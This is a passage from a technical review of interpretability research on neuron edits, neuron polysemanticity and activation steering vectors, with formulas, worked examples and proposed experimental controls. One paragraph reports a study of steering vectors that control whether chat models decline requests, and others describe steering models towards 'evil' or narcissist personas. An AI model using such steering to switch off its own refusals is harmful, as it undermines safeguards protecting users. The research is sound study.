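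These experiments involved no neuron edits, and they measured length, not subject matter. Still, they show that a single word can keep acting on a reply hundreds of tokens later, through nothing more than its presence in the text. The words "I am a fisherman" should have at least as much hold over what follows. A long and consistent fisherman's reply is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself contains anything about fishing. (An edit can also outlast an unchanged first token through the cache, as the switch from 17 to 15 showed, so identical openings don't rule out an effect either.)

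Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it states a new fact, raises the same issue. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a way to undo chosen edits while leaving others in place. They tune the reversal on the probabilities of the first token after the prompt, not on the rest of the reply, and treat whether this is enough as a separate question. It would be enough if the original first token led the model back to its old answer. One can test this by supplying that token with the edit still in place. If the old answer returns, the edit acted mostly on the opening of the reply, and the model still has the old fact to continue from.

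The opening-words test would also reveal much about the personas if the supplied text ended with the word that names the new identity. The unedited model would probably continue as a fisherman nearly every time, much as Qwen3-4B continued in Chinese after a Chinese opening. Whether the persona was new would then depend on the probability of the opening.

The evidence on the entity neurons doesn't include a free reply. The model should answer in its own words, once with the neuron edited and once without, and the unedited model should score both answers. Supplying the opening of the answer is less informative here, because the answer may be little more than a name, which the opening would already reveal.

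### Whether most neurons have one main job

If each neuron had one recognisable function, an experimenter could predict what changing the neuron would bring into a reply. For years most researchers assumed that this was hopeless because neurons are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the premise that polysemanticity is widespread.

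On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, challenged this view in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The blog thezvi quotes it at length. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the estimate treats these as two separate poles.)

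His explanation for why a neuron's patterns seem unrelated is that it starts with one and adds others related to it. One neuron responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", some Bengali text, and encoded web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, both contained "pr" words. In an image model, a neuron long famous for responding to both cats and cars seems to respond to V-shaped outlines.

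Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI judged only about 2% of neurons readable, but thezvi points out that this figure and the essay's don't measure the same thing, which weakens the comparison. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is still to come.

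Nanda's objection about definitions matters a great deal for prediction, because the more kinds of reply a label covers, the less it helps predict which one will appear. If someone labels a neuron "iy and its offshoots", pushes it, and gets a reply about home repairs, the label fits, but it would also have fitted a reply full of words ending in "iy". Cammarata also describes neurons that track specific feelings, such as righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. Pushing that neuron might bring shopping or smugness into the reply, or neither.

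These examples also describe a neuron's job by what activates it, but the content an edit introduces depends on the neuron's write direction and on how the later layers respond. Davies's "California" neuron, for instance, worked in the opposite direction from the one its input weights suggested. So even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't follow that 90% of edits have predictable results.

The size of the activation may matter as well. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons highly relevant to one concept also serve others, and that different concepts tend to occupy separate ranges of activation with little overlap. For example, a hypothetical neuron might have activations between 2 and 4 in text about taxes and between 7 and 9 in text about sailing. Setting it to 3 or to 8 could then introduce different subjects, while 40 would be outside both ranges. This is compatible with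 a version of Cammarata's claim, since he allows that neurons have some other uses at low activations. But a sweep that tries only one change in each direction could miss the differences between ranges completely.

*DPN-LE* finds that the neurons researchers have linked to personality connect personality traits with general knowledge, and that existing methods of editing them change the model's personality but lower its overall performance. An experimenter who increases the activation of a neuron labelled "cheerful" may therefore make the model produce factual errors as well as sound more cheerful, an effect the label does not indicate.

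An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would write a label for what each direction of a neuron does, then push the neuron in that direction at several strengths on prompts unrelated to the label. A judge who doesn't know which neuron produced a reply would pick the matching label from a list of twenty, so guessing would succeed 5% of the time. A success rate near 90% would mean that labels predict content about as well as one might hope from Cammarata's estimate. A rate near 5% would mean that the labels are useless for predicting what an edit introduces, though they might still accurately describe what activates the neurons.

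## What the findings mean for steering vectors

People who want to change a model's behaviour usually build a steering vector from example texts and add it to the residual stream, rather than edit a single neuron. This changes thousands of coordinates at once. Editing a neuron is a special case of adding a vector, so many of the same questions apply to steering vectors, including whether they shift the model's existing token preferences or introduce new content.

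### Building a vector from contrasting prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from only two prompts. To steer a model towards love, they ran it on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream entering a chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" one. They then scaled the difference and added it at the same layer while the model read another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the model continued with an insult when unsteered and a declaration of love when steered.

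Two prompts differ in many ways besides the intended one, so researchers often average over many examples:

$$s = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} r_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} r_\ell(x)$$

Here $D_+$ is a set of texts with the desired property, $D_-$ is a set without it, and $r_\ell(x)$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at the last token of text $x$. Steering with strength $m$ adds $m\,s$ to the stream. Averaging removes accidental differences between examples but keeps systematic ones. If every text in $D_+$ ended in "Yes" and every text in $D_-$ ended in "No", the vector would also contain the difference between those two words.

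Other vectors come from training. An optimiser starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts its numbers until the model scores better on some task, while the model's weights stay fixed.

### How a steering vector differs from a neuron edit

Adding $\delta$ to a neuron's activation adds $\delta v$ to the residual stream, where $v$ is the neuron's write direction, so $v$ is a steering vector. Overwriting the activation with a fixed value changes the stream by an amount that depends on the original activation, and therefore on the prompt. A steering vector is usually added at the same strength on every prompt, so it can more easily overshoot on prompts that already have the property being steered toward.

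A steering vector can usually be broken down into write directions in more than one way. GPT2-medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer but only 1,024 coordinates in its stream, so many different sets of neuron changes add up to the same vector. Finding a vector that works therefore doesn't show which neurons are behind the behaviour.

The formula for how logit changes alter probabilities, the thresholds for new content, and the problems with readouts apply to any edit, including adding a steering vector. The dose also has to be judged relative to the length of the residual stream. But Liu's formula for the alignment assumes that the added vector is perpendicular to the stream. This is true for most neurons' write directions but may not be for a steering vector computed as the difference between two averages of the stream.

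A steering vector contains thousands of numbers derived from text that the experimenter chose, so the argument that one number can hardly contain the name of a bus manufacturer doesn't apply to it. Turner and colleagues, for example, steered with the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation, so they supplied the topic themselves, even though the user's prompt never mentioned it.

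One also cannot predict a vector's effect by adding up the effects of neurons tested separately. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, changed coordinates of attention heads' outputs while Llama 3.2 3B translated English words into French. They tested a sample of the 16 coordinates predicted to help most, and some lowered the correct answer's logit. When they changed two coordinates together, the effects interacted, and each coordinate had a different best strength.

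### Steering as a change in prior belief

The most developed version of the reweighting account comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept $c$, such as "I am playing a narcissist". By Bayes' rule, the odds of a concept are its prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. In their account, examples in the prompt supply evidence and a steering vector changes the prior. In log-odds, this becomes

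$$\log o(c \mid x) = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the concept given the prompt $x$. On the right, $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $b$ is the log-odds without steering or examples. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ measure how strongly steering and examples affect the log-odds, and $\alpha$ reduces the effect of each additional example. Bigelow and colleagues fit all four constants to the model's behaviour.

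With invented values of $a = 2$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula gives:

| Steering strength | Probability of the concept with no examples | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.0003 | 64 |
| 0 | 0.0025 | 36 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 4 |

Each unit of strength multiplies the odds by $e^2$, whatever the prompt, so it matters most when the odds are already nearly even.

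Under this account, the probability of the concept should follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, with examples measured on the scale $N^{1-\alpha}$, and another S-shaped curve as the steering strength increases. The two effects should add in log-odds, so the formula gives the number of examples a steered model needs before its behaviour flips.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas that the model rarely adopts unprompted. For each persona, they asked the model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". All three predictions held within a moderate range of steering strengths. Predictions for strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98, and predicted flip points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The flip points are stronger evidence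 because almost any two S-shaped curves would correlate well.

The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half. A vector that merely promoted "Yes" would have produced more matching answers on the first half and fewer on the second. The vector favoured the matching answer on both halves, so later layers almost certainly combined it with the content of each statement. Although the vector reweighted two answers, it can't have done so just by promoting a fixed list of tokens.

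The formula doesn't rule out new content, since a large enough $m$ can make any concept likely, however improbable it was at first. The experiment couldn't have detected unexpected content because it measured only permitted answers. The formula also fits only averages over many prompts, and it stops fitting when steering is very strong. The vectors had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

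### Steering as conditioning on a topic

An earlier account, from Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, treats generation as a product of experts, in which several probability models multiply their scores. For a whole text $x$ and a concept $c$,

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The factor $p(x)$ is higher for plausible text, and $p(c \mid x)$ is higher for text that contains the concept. Earlier methods used a separate classifier for $p(c \mid x)$. Suau and colleagues proposed that the model already contains such a classifier, made up of "expert units" whose activations indicate whether a text contains the concept.

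If the account is right, it says what should happen to the next token. Writing $p(c \mid t)$ for the chance that the text will contain the concept if it continues with token $t$, we get

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,p(c \mid t)}{p(c)}$$

Suppose 1% of a model's stories mention birds, and a steering vector makes the model write only those stories. If stories that begin with "There" also mention birds 1% of the time, the probability of "There" doesn't change. Stories that begin with "Sparrows" always mention birds, so the probability of "Sparrows" rises a hundredfold, but if it started at one in 100,000, it is still only one in 1,000. The distribution of first tokens would hardly change, so an experimenter who measured only the first token could miss the whole effect.

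The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of the bird stories, as Wu and colleagues' idealised case does for correct answers. No story's probability can rise by more than a factor of $1/p(c)$, which is 100 in this example. The change here is a reweighting of stories, but if the topic had started with a probability of one in a million, the same formula would describe new content.

Suau and colleagues activated a concept by overwriting the $k$ best expert units with their average values on texts about it, rather than by adding a fixed vector. They prompted GPT-2 Large with "Once upon a time" and selected units for "bird". With no units overwritten, the sample was about a high-school teacher. With 60 of the 414,720 units overwritten, it mentioned an invasion of house sparrows, and with 200 it ended by repeating "bird".

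These samples are compatible with the formula up to the point of collapse. Suau and colleagues attribute the collapse to damage to $p(x)$. The samples don't show whether the bird stories kept the same relative probabilities, because checking that would require the unedited model's probabilities for many such stories. The sampling also considered only the ten most likely tokens at each step, so the absence of birds from the unedited sample is little evidence of how rare they were in that model.

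### Which tokens a vector promotes

Turner and colleagues had already looked for token-level shifts in GPT-2-XL by adding a wedding vector while the model processed 500 web documents and recording the change in each token's log-probability. The average changes were roughly normally distributed for most tokens, but a few tokens rose much more than the rest, and most of those were related to weddings. The tokens that fell most had no obvious theme and changed less than those that rose most.

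When the model wrote its own text, steering at the best layer raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. That multiplies the odds by more than 400, an increase of about 6 nats. The effect is huge, but weddings were hardly new content, since the model sometimes mentioned them without the vector.

If a vector mainly promotes tokens directly, its product with the unembedding matrix should predict how well it works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that this roughly holds for 24 pairs of contrasting concepts. Vectors built from averages worked where the concept already lined up with the model's output, and failed where the model represented it in a more complicated way. But the experiment scored the probability of one chosen token, which favours direct effects. Liu's language neuron has little direct effect on the relevant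 logits, yet changing its activation made Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese.

Last-layer vectors are the clearest case of directly promoting tokens, because no later layer can process them. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at a time to improve a model's answers to mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector alone produced more than half the improvement that full training did.

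Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix ranked "To" first. In actual replies, the vector also raised the probability of "To" the most, mainly at the first token, even though it was applied at every token. This makes sense if "To" is a plausible way to begin a solution but seldom fits later. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of each reply. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

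Most of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from choosing a better first word, after which the model could continue without steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector was less effective and mainly promoted "Step". With greedy decoding, supplying "Step" worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector kept influencing later tokens, where it wasn't needed.

Vectors trained at earlier layers behaved differently from the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues compared the average shift that each layer's vector caused at the end of the model. The last-layer vector's shift had a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 with the others, which had similarities of at least 0.75 with one another. A vector in the second-to-last layer also promoted "To", but it changed later tokens as well, for example replacing "solution" with "calculations". Much of its effect went through the last feed-forward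 block.

### Steering a few coordinates instead of all of them

A steering vector can combine helpful and harmful changes. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat, on yes-or-no questions. The head's output has 128 coordinates, and each writes in its own fixed direction, much as a neuron does.

| What they steered | Accuracy |
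|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.52% |
| The whole head, by an older method | 71.56% |
| The whole head, by a newer method | 73.70% |
| Coordinate 84 alone | 74.53% |

Steering four helpful coordinates together improved accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones lowered it. When Feng and colleagues steered single coordinates more and more strongly, the model's output converged on a different set of tokens for each. On a question whose correct answer was "yes", coordinate 84 promoted "yes" and suppressed "no", while two others promoted irrelevant or wrong tokens.

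Coordinate 84 beats the best whole-head method by only 0.83 percentage points, and it was found in a sweep over about 32 coordinates. If Feng and colleagues selected and scored it on the same questions, some of that lead could be luck. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the coordinate improves the model's judgement, because if the unsteered model answers "no" too often, any push towards "yes" will raise its score.

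Other experiments support the idea that most of a vector can be unnecessary. Across 12 tasks and three models, Ernst and colleagues typically needed to change no more than 64 coordinates of attention-head outputs to make a model perform a task without examples. These small sets, spread over several layers, outperformed the full vectors they were compared with.

### Vectors that change what later layers compute

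The opposing reading is that a vector in a middle layer changes the information that later layers use. As an invented example, suppose a model is tracking a number, currently 5, and an edit changes its internal record to 8. The model should then answer 10 if told to add 2, and 16 if told to double the number. An edit that only promoted the token "10" would promote it after either instruction.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, report an edit of the first kind. They trained a model on the intermediate steps of a task that required tracking a changing state. This created an internal register that they could edit, and the model applied the next operation to the edited value. This is the best evidence for the opposing reading, because the answer depended on both the edit and a later instruction.

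However, they had trained the model in a way that created the register, and ordinary steering vectors in Qwen and Llama models didn't behave like edits to a register. When Shih and colleagues replaced the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally has when it performs the target task, they got less than 2% of the effect of replacing the activations in all remaining layers. Steering vectors the size of a natural change had similarly little effect. The vectors that worked were 77 times the size of a typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they achieved 54% and 82% of the full effect, respectively. These large vectors may still have altered later computation, but not by recreating the state the model normally uses.

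In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that control whether a chat model declines a request. They measured how much of the effect passed through each connection between components in the later layers. In three models, 8 to 11% of the connections from the steered layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits. If the vectors had acted only directly on the output, the single connection from the steered layer to the output would have been enough.

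The most important connections led to feed-forward blocks, to the output, and to the values that attention heads pass on. Almost none led to the queries and keys, which determine where heads attend. When Cheng and colleagues froze all the attention scores at their unsteered levels, steering became only 8.83% less effective, so the vector changed what the heads passed on much more than where they attended.

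The two readings are compatible, since one describes the output and the other describes how the model produces it. Steering vectors added at the last layer can only promote and suppress tokens directly, whereas the effects of those added at middle layers depend heavily on later layers. Like neuron edits, vectors added at either point can introduce new content.

### Why steering works on some prompts and not others

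Bigelow and colleagues' formula gives every prompt the same shift in log-odds, which works for averages but not for individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes vectors that help on average but do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. For example, if a vector shifts the log-odds by +3 on 80% of prompts and by -2 on the rest, the average shift is +2 even though a fifth of the prompts shift the wrong way.

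Braun tested 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated positive from negative examples well. His explanation is that a single straight direction can't approximate every behaviour closely enough.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) casts more doubt on predicting steering success from separation, citing work in which such predictions didn't always match the outcome. It argues that concepts can interfere with each other inside a model even when they are logically independent, so better examples can't remove all the unreliability.

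*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to avoid the straight-line problem. Moving activations along the curved surface on which they naturally lie changed the outputs smoothly, in an order that resembled the model's ordinary behaviour. Adding a straight vector produced outputs far from that pattern.

### What a successful result supports

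If changing a vector's strength reliably changes a model's behaviour, the vector gives causal control over that behaviour. Even this modest claim requires a correct description of the behaviour. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes steering Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" and using a judge model to detect evil content. The judge detected an early increase, but much of that increase came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which it had wrongly counted as evil.

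Saying that a model represents a concept along a steering vector is a bigger claim than saying that the vector changes the model's output. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), it requires evidence that the vector corresponds to a variable the model itself uses. The vector should work on other kinds of text, affect little besides the concept, and combine sensibly with the rest of the computation. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector improves mathematical accuracy, but most of its benefit comes from the word "To", so it would be odd to say that it represents mathematical reasoning.

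Successful steering doesn't show that a vector's direction is the only one that represents the concept, either. Cheng and colleagues used three methods to build vectors for the same behaviour. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet they worked through largely the same connections. Braun likewise found that different styles of training prompt produced vectors that differed in direction but performed similarly.

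A steered reply is also poor evidence of what the model would do without steering. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering almost always puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce exactly. A persona that appears under steering may therefore never appear in ordinary use. However, a prompt might still produce the same reply, because different internal states can produce the same text. The paper also leaves open how close a prompt could come to a steered state.

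Turner and colleagues hoped that steering could produce text that no prompt brings out. They imagined a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, which would give eloquent mathematics a low probability because it had never seen any. Activating its eloquence and its mathematical ability together might produce some. This would be new content built from abilities the model already had, but they raised it only as a possibility and didn't test it.

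### Changing the logits directly

Experimenters can test whether a steering vector does more than promote tokens by comparing it with a direct change to the logits. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) show how much a simple change of this kind can do. They compared word frequencies in labelled texts to find tokens typical of a style, such as polite writing. At each step, they added a constant to the logits of whichever of the model's most likely candidates were most typical of that style.

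With Llama 3.1 8B, a judge model found the intended reading level in 84.5% of rewritten texts, compared with 37.1% when An and colleagues only asked for it in the prompt. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. These models had no chat training, so prompting was a weak baseline, and the comparison didn't include steering vectors. The results still show that reweighting likely tokens can change a property of the whole text. If a steering vector makes replies more polite, that alone is therefore not evidence that it does more than reweight likely tokens.

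A matched control would test whether a fixed preference for certain tokens is enough to explain the steering. Researchers would measure how the steering vector changes each token's logit on one set of prompts and average the changes into a fixed list, with a separate list for the first token. On new prompts, they would add this list to the unsteered model's logits, scaled so that the KL divergence from the unsteered model matches the steering vector's. If the replies are much the same as the steered model's, a fixed preference is enough. In the example of the edited number, no fixed list would give 10 after one instruction and 16 after the other.

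The list of logit changes has to come from other prompts, because copying the exact changes at every token of the same reply would reproduce the steered model's output perfectly, whatever the vector had done inside the model. Huang and Liu ran a small version of this test when they tried to predict an edited distribution from other prompts, and their prediction missed the switch from 17 to 15.

The matched change doesn't test every claim, so other controls are needed alongside it:

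| Claim about the vector | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It has a specific effect on the behaviour | Random vectors of the same length at the same layer | They change the behaviour about as much |
| It does more than promote a fixed set of tokens | A matched change to the logits | The replies are much the same |
| It does more than choose the opening | The same opening words without the vector | Most of the effect remains |
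| It recreates a state the model normally uses | A push the size of a natural change | The effect nearly disappears |
| It represents the concept | New kinds of prompt and unrelated tasks | The effect doesn't carry over, or it spreads to everything |
| It reveals what the model does unprompted | Many unsteered samples without a probability cut-off | The content never appears |

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends using unrelated tasks on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%. If steering ruins that performance, the paper treats the vector as a bias towards certain answer labels rather than an improvement in reasoning. It also recommends counting how often each label appears before and after steering, and checking whether the vector points towards those labels in the unembedding matrix. These checks would show whether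 Feng and colleagues' coordinate 84 helps the model tell true statements from false ones or just makes it say "yes" more often.
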